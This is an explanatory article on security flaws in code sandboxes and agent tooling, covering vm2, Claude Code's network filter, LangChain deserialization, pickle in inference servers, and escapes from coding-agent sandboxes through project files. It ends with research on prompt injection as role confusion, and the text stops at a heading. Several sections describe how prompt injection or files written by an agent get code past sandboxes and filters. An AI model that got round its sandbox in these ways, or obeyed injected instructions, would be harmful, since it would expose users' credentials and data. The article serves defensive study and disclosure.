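In September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) reported a critical flaw of a different type. A host can give vm2 an allowlist of modules (packages of code) that the sandbox may load. Once vm2 had approved one module's path, it also accepted other paths that began with the same characters. For example, approving `/modules/blue` would also let the sandbox load `/modules/blue-black`.

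| Advisory published in 2026 | Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | CVE-2026-22709 | 9.8 | 3.10.2 | One of two promise routes had no filter |
| May | CVE-2026-44000 | 6.5 | 3.11.0 | A promise delivered an unwrapped host object |
| June | CVE-2026-47208 | 10.0 | 3.11.4 | Escape involving promises |
| August | GHSA-m283-3h24-438v | 9.9 | 3.11.6 | vm2 did not clean an error's cause |
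| September | CVE-2026-100721 | Critical | 3.12.2 | Approval of one path covered similar paths |

These are only a sample. GitLab's list has 45 vm2 advisories for 2026, through late September, and it leaves out at least one, CVE-2026-47208. Kodem's *vm2 vulnerabilities* gives severities for 25 of the most recent: 15 critical, five high and five medium.

Some of these flaws let sandboxed code crash the host or run past its time limit, but not escape, and many matter only if the host has turned on an optional feature. Several others come from mismatched readings of names rather than leaked objects. In one, vm2 checked a file path without following symbolic links and Node then followed them, a mismatch similar to the one in runc.

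The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. When version 3.11.5 was the latest, Snyk listed no known flaws in it. GitLab's list now includes several escapes from that version, some of which work only on Node 26, a newer release. XmiliaH's complaint about Node still seems to apply.

vm2 is not the only project of this kind to have ended: Cohere, an AI company, retired its code sandbox Terrarium after CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) disclosed a flaw on 21 April, and version 1.0.1, which fixed it, was the last release.

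### One conversion that returned the original

CVE-2026-44000 is one of the easiest of these flaws to follow, though not the most serious. Suppose the host gives the sandbox a function that looks up a customer's order in a database. The lookup takes a moment, so the function returns a promise. When the order arrives, the promise passes it to a function that the sandboxed program supplied.

The order is a host object, so vm2 should wrap it at that point. vm2 had two functions that could do this. One, `from()`, wrapped the object in a proxy. The other, `ensureThis()`, looked for a match in the table of prototypes and returned the object unchanged if it found none.

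The code for promises used `ensureThis()`, so a host object itself could enter the sandbox, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44000* (2026). The sandboxed program could then change the object directly and confirm that it was the same one the host was using.

A value that already belongs to the sandbox needs no conversion, so returning it unchanged is reasonable. But a value can also be missing from the table because vm2 did not recognise a host object, and returning that object unchanged was the most dangerous option. Throwing an error or returning an empty value would have broken some programs without exposing the host.

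runc's developers had made a similar assumption when a missing `/dev/null` produced the same error as a missing file that runc was supposed to hide. In both cases, the code took "not found" to mean that there was nothing to protect.

The flaw is rated medium because the effects the advisory describes are limited to reading and changing some of the host's data. vm2's proxies also normally pass a program's changes on to the host's object, unless the host has made the object read-only. But a proxy lets vm2 examine each operation and refuse it, which vm2 could not do here.

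### Whether to keep repairing such sandboxes

Simek now maintains vm2 with documentation that says people will probably find new escapes, users must update promptly, and vm2 should never be the only defence. The documentation describes vm2 as suitable when the code comes from a fairly trusted source, such as a plugin author the company has vetted, and other layers limit the damage. It strongly recommends using something else for code from completely untrusted sources.

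Semgrep, a security company, doubts that such repairs can ever make vm2 secure. Its article *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* describes Node's `vm` module, on which vm2 depends, as notoriously insecure and suggests the approach had reached a dead end. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) reports that vm2 had eight advisories in the year before it was discontinued, seven of them within four months. It compares the repairs to whack-a-mole and says there will always be ways around such filters.

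Neither position recommends vm2 for running arbitrary code from strangers. They differ mainly over whether the project is worth continuing for everyone else. One reason to continue is that people still downloaded vm2 more than a million times a week after repairs stopped, and those users are better off with a patched version than an abandoned one. But regular new versions may persuade people that the latest one is safe.

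The record since 2023 supports Semgrep on the technical question. A sandbox that wraps objects has to cover every route by which an object could cross between host and sandbox, and both JavaScript and Node keep adding routes. vm2 had dozens of advisories in a year, several of them for ways around earlier repairs, with no sign that its flaws are running out.

Simek's conditions also exclude many agents, because the code they run is hard to describe as coming from a fairly trusted source. Even if the model is well behaved, an agent that reads web pages or email can end up running code that a stranger has influenced through prompt injection.

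### Letting no objects cross

ShadowRealm, a proposed addition to JavaScript, would let a program create a new environment in the same process, with its own global object and built-in functions. Its rule for what can pass between the two environments is simpler than vm2's approach. Only functions and primitive values, such as numbers and text, could pass, and trying to pass any other object would cause an error.

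According to JavaScript Weekly, the proposal is so strict because an object that crossed with its prototype link intact would still be linked to the environment it came from. Copying only the object would not help, because the copy would have the same link.

The draft specification from TC39 (2025), the committee that standardises JavaScript, also requires that code in a ShadowRealm never be able to observe the identity of an object from any other environment. Features built into the browser or other program that runs the JavaScript must not provide a way around this rule.

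CVE-2026-44000 could not have happened in the same way under this rule, because neither the promise nor the order could have crossed the boundary. Functions can cross only because each side gets a wrapper that applies the same restriction to arguments and results. Developers of such a system have far fewer cases to get right than vm2's developers, who have to make every kind of object usable on the other side.

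ShadowRealm would still be a poor sandbox for hostile code. Blink's *Intent to Prototype* describes it as a way to run trusted code and "not a generic sandboxing primitive for security purposes". Code inside a ShadowRealm shares memory with the code outside it, so a type confusion bug in V8 could let either one change the other even if no object passes between them.

Browser makers have been cautious about ShadowRealm too. In *Enable ShadowRealm*, Ms2ger (2024) asked the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, to turn the feature on. Yusuke Suzuki replied that the developers were "really conservative" and wanted to know what other browsers planned. In February 2025 the proposal was at stage 2.7 of TC39's process, which ends at stage 4.

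### A separate engine instance or process

isolated-vm, which Simek recommended to vm2's users in 2023, runs untrusted code in a second instance of V8 with its own heap. An object in one heap cannot link directly to an object in the other, so the host has to copy values across or deliberately create a reference. vm2's documentation rates it as fast, but adds that it is in maintenance mode and needs manual updates to V8.

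The documentation also lists isolated-vm among the options that provide "true process or hardware-level isolation", which overstates the isolation it provides. The two instances of V8 usually run in one process, so memory corruption in one could still reach the other. Updating promptly matters a great deal because attackers often find flaws in V8.

A separate process has its own memory, which the operating system keeps apart from the host's. The host and the sandbox can then exchange only bytes, so they must serialize their objects (turn them into bytes or text). One vm2 user in the 2023 discussion already ran vm2 inside a second process and sent back only the result. The host must still restrict the second process, because otherwise code that takes it over can read the same files as the user who started it.

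For many agents, copying has few drawbacks. Tool results often reach the model as text already, and the interface Anthropic describes in *Scaling Managed Agents* returns only a string. The weather report could be sent as JSON without losing any information. But a program that calls a tool thousands of times would run more slowly. A tool that returns something like an open database connection would also need a different design, because a connection can't be copied as text.

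Passing copies instead of live objects also doesn't prevent the host from sharing too much. Kodem lists a medium-severity flaw in which the text of vm2's errors revealed where files were stored on the host, and an exact copy of that text would have revealed the same locations. The receiving side also has to rebuild objects from the copied text, which is safe only if the text can't control what kinds of object are built.

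## A coding agent's network filter that misread an empty list and a host name

A sandboxed program can request a connection to a server by sending the trusted side the server's name as text. No live object crosses the boundary, so vm2's problems do not arise, but the two sides can still interpret the text differently. Claude Code's network filter had a flaw of this kind until spring 2026. An earlier, simpler flaw in the same filter let commands connect to any server when the user's list of permitted servers was empty.

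### How Claude Code limits network access

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It added a sandbox where commands could run mostly without interruption, which cut requests by 84%. The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

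Claude Code uses existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, to make the operating system block direct network connections from a command and any program it starts. Connections must go through the proxy described in the first section, which checks each requested host name against an allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the allowlist starts empty, and the user's permission settings determine what happens when a command requests a server that is not on it.

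As of May 2026, the built-in proxy filtered traffic by host name alone and did not decrypt it. Anthropic suggested that organisations needing a stronger check replace the proxy with one that decrypts traffic.

The sandbox is much less strict about reading files. By default, a command can read most of the machine, including files that hold cloud service keys, and it inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Hostile code, which might get in through prompt injection, could collect valuable data this way. The network restriction is supposed to stop it from sending that data anywhere.

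### An empty list that removed the restriction

An empty allowlist let commands connect to any server, although the documentation said it would block all network access. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the flaw under sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. It credits the user bendrucker with reporting the flaw and gives 0.0.16 as the fixed version.

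Miggo, a security company, traces the flaw to a single line of code that checked whether the allowlist had any entries. The code used the result to decide whether the sandbox needed its proxy, which was sensible because a proxy has nothing to do when no traffic is allowed. But it also used the result to decide whether to restrict the network at all. An empty list therefore removed the operating system's block along with the proxy, although the block alone would have done what the user wanted.

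Users who chose the strictest setting got no restriction, though adding one approved server would have turned the restriction on. In the notation of the first section, most flaws depend on an unusual x that the two sides read differently, but here the filter misread the policy P. The user's policy allowed no servers, and the filter enforced one that allowed all of them, so hostile code did not have to send anything unusual.

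This kind of failure is easy to miss. Users complain when a filter blocks too much and breaks their downloads, but they see no errors when it blocks nothing. A user could have discovered the problem only by trying to reach a server that the filter should have refused.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10. This seems low for a flaw that disabled the whole network restriction. However, an attacker still had to get hostile code into the sandbox, and the flaw did not let that code change files outside it.

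### Why "empty" and "unset" are easy to confuse

Suppose the paint shop's list of permitted colours is blank. The owner may have banned every colour, or may never have written a list. A clerk who has only the blank sheet cannot tell whether to refuse every colour or allow them all.

Software often loses this distinction early, because programmers commonly replace a missing list with an empty one so that the rest of the program does not need separate code for that case. The sandbox's code did this too. The developers intended no restriction for a user who had set no list, but after the substitution the code could not distinguish that user from one who had deliberately allowed nothing. Some programming languages make this mistake easier. In Python, the shortest way to test whether a list has been supplied gives the same result for an empty list as for no list.

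People are also used to filters that show everything when nothing is selected. On a shopping website, ticking no colours usually brings up shoes in every colour. An empty list of forbidden servers should likewise permit everything, but an empty list of allowed servers should permit nothing. Claude Code's settings include both kinds of list.

The repair separated the two decisions. The sandbox now restricts the network whenever the user has configured network settings, and it starts the proxy only if the allowlist has at least one entry. With an empty list, the operating system's block stays on and no proxy runs.

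Developers of other sandboxes also have to decide what an unset list means. Docker's sandbox for agents prompts users to choose a starting policy if they have not chosen one. In a sandbox from Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, the default changes once a developer sets a list of allowed hosts, so the code has to check both whether a list exists and what it contains.

### One host name with two endings

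The flaw that Anthropic fixed in 2026 is more like the mismatches in JSON parsers. The filter and the operating system's resolver, which looks up the network address for a host name, identified different points as the end of the name. The filter therefore approved one name, the resolver looked up another, and the proxy connected to a server that the user had never allowed.

JavaScript and C record where a piece of text ends in different ways. JavaScript stores the text's length. C, the language of many operating-system interfaces, puts a special character after the text and stops reading when it reaches that character. Both languages read ordinary text the same way, but if the special character also appears within the text, C code stops there while JavaScript reads to the end.

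Here f(x) is the whole host name and g(x) is a shortened one. The condition P is true of f(x) but false of g(x), even though each side followed its own rules.

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported the flaw to Anthropic. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, quotes Guan as saying that users should treat the whole period as a possible data leak if their machine held credentials and their allowlist had a wildcard, an entry that approves every name under a domain. SecurityWeek's report does not mention any thefts.

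In 2009, security researchers showed that website certificates had the same problem. A certificate is meant to confirm that whoever runs a website controls its host name. A company issuing certificates might read the whole requested name, while a browser stopped at the special character. Someone could obtain a certificate for a name under their own domain, and the browser would accept it for somebody else's website. Browser developers fixed this, but any new program that passes text between the two conventions can repeat the mistake.

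In an article on 25 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the standard isolation tools in its products had held up, while the parts it had built around them had failed. The article does not mention either of these flaws, but both fit that description, since neither came from a weakness in Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

### The dispute over disclosure

Most of the dates below come from SecurityWeek. Guan says that both flaws were present from the day the sandbox became generally available.

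| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available |
| 26 November 2025 | A Claude Code update fixes the empty-list flaw |
| 4 December 2025 | GitLab and INCIBE list the empty-list flaw |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic adds the host-name fix to sandbox-runtime's public code |
| 31 March 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Code 2.1.88, which it says contains the fix |
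| 3 April 2026 | Guan reports the host-name flaw |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Code 2.1.90, the first fixed version according to Guan |
| 20 May 2026 | Guan publishes the details |

Guan objects that Anthropic issued no advisory or CVE number for the host-name flaw and did not mention it in the release notes. The empty-list flaw got a CVE number, but only for sandbox-runtime, a library that Guan says most Claude Code users do not know exists. Guan asked for a CVE number that covered Claude Code, and according to Lyons, Anthropic declined because "the root cause is in the library". Guan argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people without a sandbox know they have no boundary.

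Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the host-name flaw before Guan reported it. It therefore closed the report as a duplicate. A spokesperson told Lyons that anyone can view the fix in the public code.

Guan does not dispute Anthropic's timeline, and the two sides agree on most of the facts. In its reply, Anthropic explains why it treated the report as a duplicate, but Guan's main complaint is that nobody told the users. Guan has the better case on that point. Few users will read a library's code changes to find out whether their sandbox had been working. Automatic updates would have delivered the fix to many people, but those who update manually had no reason to hurry. Without a notice, even people who had the fix would not have known to check whether data had already left their machines.

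An advisory would probably also have settled which version fixed the flaw. The two candidates came out within days of each other, so which one it was hardly affects how long users were exposed. But anyone still using 2.1.88 or 2.1.89 has conflicting information about whether they are protected.

Anthropic has published advisories for Claude Code itself in other cases. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reproduces one dated 3 December 2025, about a shell-parsing flaw that could lead Claude Code to accept a command as read-only when the command could run arbitrary code. According to the advisory, users with automatic updates already had the fix and everyone else should update. In November 2026, rulestack (2026) described another sandbox-related flaw with a CVE number for Claude Code itself, so Anthropic's practice may have changed since Guan's complaint.

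### Checking a host name and using the same one

A filter can avoid this kind of mismatch by rejecting malformed names before comparing them with anything. Host names normally contain only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, and names in other scripts can be encoded in the same characters. A filter that accepts only these characters would have refused the ambiguous name. Chrome's developers had a harder job with pseudo handles, because they had to list the bad values and could not be sure they had found them all.

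The proxy should also parse the name once, then use the result for both the comparison and the connection. In the paint shop, the counter program could write a new order containing only the colour it had read and send that to the machine. If a customer had written two colours, the second would never reach the machine.

Even a correctly parsed host name can lead to different addresses at different times, much as a path can lead to different files. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a proxy that looks up a host name before allowing a connection to it, and refuses the connection if the lookup fails or takes too long. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check and says complete protection would require the connection to use the address that the check approved. runc's developers took a similar approach with files when they made runc open a file, check it and keep using the same descriptor.

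### Defaults that fail open

A security system fails open if it allows access after an error, and fails closed if it blocks access. Codex's proxy fails closed when it cannot look up a host name. Developers sometimes choose to make a system fail open, but Claude Code's sandbox did so by mistake when its allowlist was empty.

Anthropic chose this for the case mentioned in the first section, in which Claude Code's sandbox cannot start and commands run without it. This lets a developer keep working on a computer that lacks some component. Claude Code also shows a warning, which partly answers Guan's objection, since users find out that they have no boundary. But the warning does little good if the agent is working overnight with nobody there to read it.

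Claude Code can also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if the restrictions made it fail. The user has to agree, but people who approve 93% of requests will probably approve most of these too. Users can turn this option off, and then every command has to run in the sandbox unless they have listed it as an exception.

An early version of Claude Cowork allowed no such exceptions, because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and nothing outside had the authority to grant one. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and the agent could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine but kept running the agent's code inside it. The agent can now respond when the virtual machine fails, and the virtual machine still limits the files and servers that the code can reach.

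## Serialized data that chose which objects an agent framework would build

A program that receives a copy instead of a live object has to rebuild the object from data. If that data determines the object's type, whoever wrote the data has some control over what code runs. LangChain, a framework for building AI agents, had a flaw of this kind until December 2025. Programs that load AI models from files have had more serious ones.

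### From object to bytes and back

An object in a running program is usually spread across memory. It may hold a number directly but only a reference to a list stored elsewhere, and another program cannot use that reference. Serialization follows the references and writes the contents in order, as bytes or text. Deserialization reads that output and builds new objects with the same contents.

Suppose the paint shop's computer has an order object with the colour blue and the quantity 2. In JSON, this becomes a record with two names and two values. JSON has numbers, text, lists and a few other basic types, but no standard way to record that this was an order. When a program reads the record, the instruction to build an order has to come from the program's own code.

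Other formats, such as Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, also store the name of the type. According to Python's *pickle* manual page, a saved object includes the name of its class (the definition of its type, including its functions) but none of the class's code. When a program loads the object, Python finds the class by name and fills in the saved values. This lets a programmer fix a bug in the class and still load objects saved before the fix.

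Some objects need more than that. An object that holds a large table of numbers might have to read them from a separate file, so pickle also lets a class specify a function to call during loading. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some instructions create a number or a list, while others import a function by name and call it. By default, the file can call almost any function available to the program, even one unrelated to restoring objects.

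The writer of a pickle file chooses both the values and their types, whereas with JSON the reader's code chooses the types. In the notation of the first section, x is the file, f(x) is the set of saved values that a user expects, and g(x) is the program that Python runs to rebuild them.

### Early warnings and the Java flaws of 2015

The manual for Python 3.1, released in 2009, already warned programmers never to unpickle data from an untrusted source.

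Java's built-in serialization caused similar trouble on a larger scale. Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff described the general problem at a conference in January 2015. That November, Stephen Breen found that Apache Commons Collections, a Java library, contained a class that could run code chosen by whoever wrote the data. Affected products included WebSphere, JBoss and Jenkins, according to CERT/CC's *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015).

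A vulnerable program would build objects of any class available to it, including classes it never otherwise used. A library could be deserializing data for the program even if its developers had written no deserialization code.

New versions of Apache Commons Collections disabled the dangerous feature. But the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* warned that installing them would not make an application safe, because other libraries had classes that could serve the same purpose. The data could still choose those classes. CERT/CC knew of no full solution and advised developers to redesign their applications.

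### LangChain's reserved key

LangChain saves objects such as chat messages and prompt templates as JSON. Since JSON does not record an object's class, LangChain adds the class name to each saved object, along with a reserved key that marks the object as one of LangChain's. When LangChain loads a record with this key, it builds an object of the named class. It treats records without the key as ordinary data.

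This is safe only if nobody else can write the key. According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), LangChain did not escape ordinary data that contained the key, meaning it did not mark the key as plain data with no special meaning. A record supplied by a user or a model could therefore look exactly like a saved LangChain object, and LangChain would build that object when it loaded the text.

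Imagine that the paint shop's owner leaves instructions for the staff in the same folder as customers' orders, and marks each one with a star. A customer hands in an order with a star on it. The clerk who files it knows it came from a customer, but whoever opens the folder the next morning sees the star and assumes the owner wrote it.

Here f(x) is ordinary data and g(x) is a LangChain object. Unusually, the same framework, and often the same running program, made both readings. Developers had fairly good reason to trust the saved text because their own application had written it.

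An attacker could exploit the flaw without direct access to the application, by using prompt injection to influence what a model put in its response's fields for additional details. Some of LangChain's streaming functions, which deliver a model's output as it arrives, serialized these fields and loaded them again internally. The advisory describes this as the most common way to attack the flaw.

The advisory lists two main consequences. First, an attacker could extract secrets from the application's environment variables, because LangChain could fill in saved references to secrets while loading an object. This depended on a setting that was on by default. Second, an attacker could make LangChain build objects with settings the attacker chose, and objects of some classes contact a server or open a file as soon as they are created.

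LangChain already limited loading to classes in its own trusted packages, so the flaw was narrower than the ones in Java, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) still rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same problem, according to GitHub's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025).

### What the repair changed

LangChain fixed the Python flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. According to its documentation, *load*, the framework now puts a wrapper around any ordinary record that contains the reserved key. On loading, it removes the wrapper and returns the contents as ordinary data. In the paint shop, the clerk would put every starred order in an envelope labelled "customer", and the morning staff would treat whatever was inside as an order. Customers who brought their own envelopes would gain nothing, because the staff would treat the contents of those as an order too.

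The other changes affect loading, and they limit the damage if a record gets past the escaping:

- LangChain now builds only classes on an allowlist, which by default covers its core types.
- It no longer reads secrets from environment variables unless the developer turns that on.
- By default, it refuses templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run code.

GitHub lists these three as breaking changes, meaning that some existing applications would need new settings to keep working.

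GitHub's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), published in May, reported that some data could still avoid the escaping. Several older functions also loaded data with the broadest available allowlist when a narrower one would have been enough. An attacker might, for example, insert false messages into a saved chat history, which the application could later show to the model as part of the conversation. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed the flaw, and LangChain's developers decided to retire the older functions.

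Escaping is hard to get completely right because the framework's marks are in the same text as other people's data. According to the advisory, the May flaw was unlikely to affect applications that reduced each request to plain text, which has no keys to misinterpret, before giving it to LangChain.

### Pickle inside AI inference servers

An inference server runs a trained model and answers requests. Large servers divide the work among several processes or machines, which have to send each other objects, and pickle makes that easy.

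In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two flaws in SGLang, an open-source inference server. Two of its optional components, one for generating media and one for spreading part of the model's work across machines, unpickled data from the network without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach them could run code on the server. A third flaw was in a script that replays saved crash records and also used pickle. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three flaws (CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 and CVE-2026-3989).

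A malicious model file could run code on another server, vLLM. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted way of loading pickle files, but vLLM left it off by default when loading models downloaded from the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) lists the fix in version 0.7.0.

Researchers at Oligo Security found the same insecure use of pickle in many inference frameworks, according to BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, so a message could no longer name a function to call. NVIDIA instead added an authentication code to messages in version 0.18.2 of its TensorRT-LLM software, so the server could reject messages from senders without the key. This depends on keeping the key secret and on trusting every process that has it.

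### How common pickle still is

Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing AI models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined its 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. The repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. People loaded pickle files less often than this, because most of the downloads were from repositories that also offered a safer format.

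*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate among newer models. Of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, with 9,544 such files in total. The two studies identified pickle files in slightly different ways, but most of the difference in rates is probably due to the models' age. New projects increasingly use safer formats, while old files stay online and people keep downloading them. Some new projects still use pickle, and the most popular pickle file in the newer study came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

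Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones. Both studies tested scanners, which inspect a file before anyone loads it. Kellas and colleagues also tested restricted loaders, which block certain operations while a file loads.

| Tool | Type | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
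| ModelTracer | Scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Loader | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Scanner | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |

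The newer study's percentages exclude files that a scanner could not analyse, about a fifth of the total for ModelScan. Each team also built its own test collection and got the best overall result with its own tool, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Most scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it uses, which causes many of the false alarms. For example, some image-recognition models use a general Python function for looking up part of an object, which is harmless there but could also be used by an attacker. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the newer study "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

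False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If PickleScan's false-alarm rate applied to all 9,544 files, the scanner would flag about 2,700 harmless ones. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, much as Claude Code's users came to approve nearly every request.

DITTO tries to work out what a file does with each function. It simulates loading the file without running the risky steps, then asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary model loading. With a false-positive rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 67 harmless files instead of 2,700. But its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

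### Formats that contain only data

Hugging Face designed the Safetensors format to store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without any way to run code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A loader needs very few operations to read the file, and none of them imports or calls a function named in it.

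Safetensors is the best of the remedies for weights because it prevents the file from choosing which objects to build, as a pickle file can, instead of trying to detect bad choices. It is now the default format on Hugging Face. Its main limitation is that it covers only the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which can run when a user loads the model, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines the risks of that code. Safetensors also doesn't check whether the weights will make a model behave badly.

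Projects that switch formats often keep the old pickle file for compatibility, so a user may still load it. Many programs also need to save more than tables of numbers.

JSON is a data-only format, so reading it does not by itself run code. But LangChain had added class names to its JSON and built objects from them, which brought back part of the problem that JSON avoids. A data-only format helps only if the program reading it does not use the data to decide which types of object to build.

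### Lists of permitted types

A program that needs richer objects can restrict which types it will build. PyTorch's restricted loader does this with an allowlist of functions and classes, and it stopped all 84 malicious files in the test by Kellas and colleagues. PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6.

It is hard to make the list long enough. PyTorch's loader refused at least one file in 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle. The maintainers of flair, a library for processing text, switched the restriction off so that their models would load, which left users with no list. PickleBall analyses each library's source code and produces a separate list for it. With these lists, it loaded more harmless models than PyTorch's loader and stopped every malicious one, but it also blocked a fifth of the harmless ones.

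A list of permitted types also does not control what those types do. LangChain warns that saved objects are "executable configuration rather than plain text", because their settings can affect how an application behaves, including which servers it contacts. It still documents the default list as unsafe for untrusted data, and advises developers not to load such data or, if they must, to permit only chat messages or a short list of classes they have chosen themselves. Chat messages run no code of their own when LangChain builds them, but a list that permits them also lets forged ones through.

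### Signatures

OpenSSF's *pyscg-0023*, a guide to writing secure Python, recommends signing data that crosses a trust boundary. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the data, and the receiver checks the code before deserializing the data. If someone without the key changes the data, the check fails.

Signing works well between two parts of the same system, such as the processes of an inference server. It is less useful for models from strangers, because a valid signature shows who published a file, not whether it is safe.

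Signing the serialized data would not have prevented the attack on LangChain through a model's response. The application serialized the response itself, so it would have signed the attacker's data along with its own, and the signature would have been valid when the application loaded the data again.

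## Files and tool outputs that are read as instructions

LangChain's flaw depended on a reserved key that turned ordinary text into an object. AI agents face a more general version of this problem, because much of the text they handle can be data or instructions, depending on what reads it next. An agent may write a file as data, and a program outside the sandbox may later treat it as settings or code. The same confusion occurs with incoming text when an agent opens a web page or an email for its task and the model follows an instruction hidden in it.

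### Project files that the host's programs run

Sandboxes for coding agents usually let the agent write anywhere in the project folder and protect everything outside it. But some files in that folder tell other programs on the developer's computer how to build, test or check the project, and the developer's editor may act on them automatically.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar, the security company where all three researchers work, published the findings in July. In almost every case, the agent got around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

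In the notation of the first section, x is the file, f(x) is the sandbox's reading of it as data in a folder where the agent may write, and g(x) is the editor's reading of it as instructions from the developer. The policy lets the agent write data but not run programs outside the sandbox.

Three of the findings, all in Cursor, fit this description closely. The agent changed files in the project, and a part of Cursor outside the sandbox then ran a program that those files specified. In the Codex CLI finding, which involved a list of safe commands, Codex approved a command because its name suggested that it only read data, although some of its arguments could make it do more. Another finding was that three of the tools let the agent contact a privileged background service on the same computer, which could then do things for the agent that the sandbox would have blocked.

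| Tool | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | 1 | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | 1 | Fixed, with a published advisory |
| Antigravity | 2 | Google accepted the reports as valid but lowered their severity |

Google considered the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a project that contained a prompt injection. This requirement makes an attack only somewhat harder, since developers often open other people's projects and coding agents routinely read documentation, bug reports and code written by strangers.

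Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as widespread. Still, the developers fixed five of the seven flaws, which suggests they also took them seriously.

The editors' trust in project files used to be reasonable, because people wrote these files and their colleagues reviewed them. V8's developers had a similar problem when their new sandbox left ordinary counts and lengths where an attacker could change them, while the code that used them still depended on their being correct.

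Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent changes a file that can start a program, and recording whether the user or the agent wrote each file. They also recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. The last measure seems the most dependable, because it does not require a complete list of dangerous files or a user who reads every request.

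### One stream of text

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and its own earlier reasoning. The harness puts markers around each part to show its role, such as "user" or "tool output". Developers train models to give the system's instructions priority over the user's, and to use tool output as information without obeying it.

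The markers are only text that the model has learned to interpret. Nothing in the model's design stops it from obeying a sentence marked as tool output. A network filter can refuse a host name that contains forbidden characters, but an order in English uses the same characters and grammar as any other sentence.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models track these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

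The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the model's reasoning was reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's text. The model apparently identified the source of the text mainly by its style.

Here, f(x) is the role the harness assigns to a piece of text, and g(x) is the role the model infers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

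This correlation alone does not show that the confusion causes the attacks to succeed. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded the attack text to remove its imitated style but keep its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence of causation because they changed only the wording.

### How much training has helped

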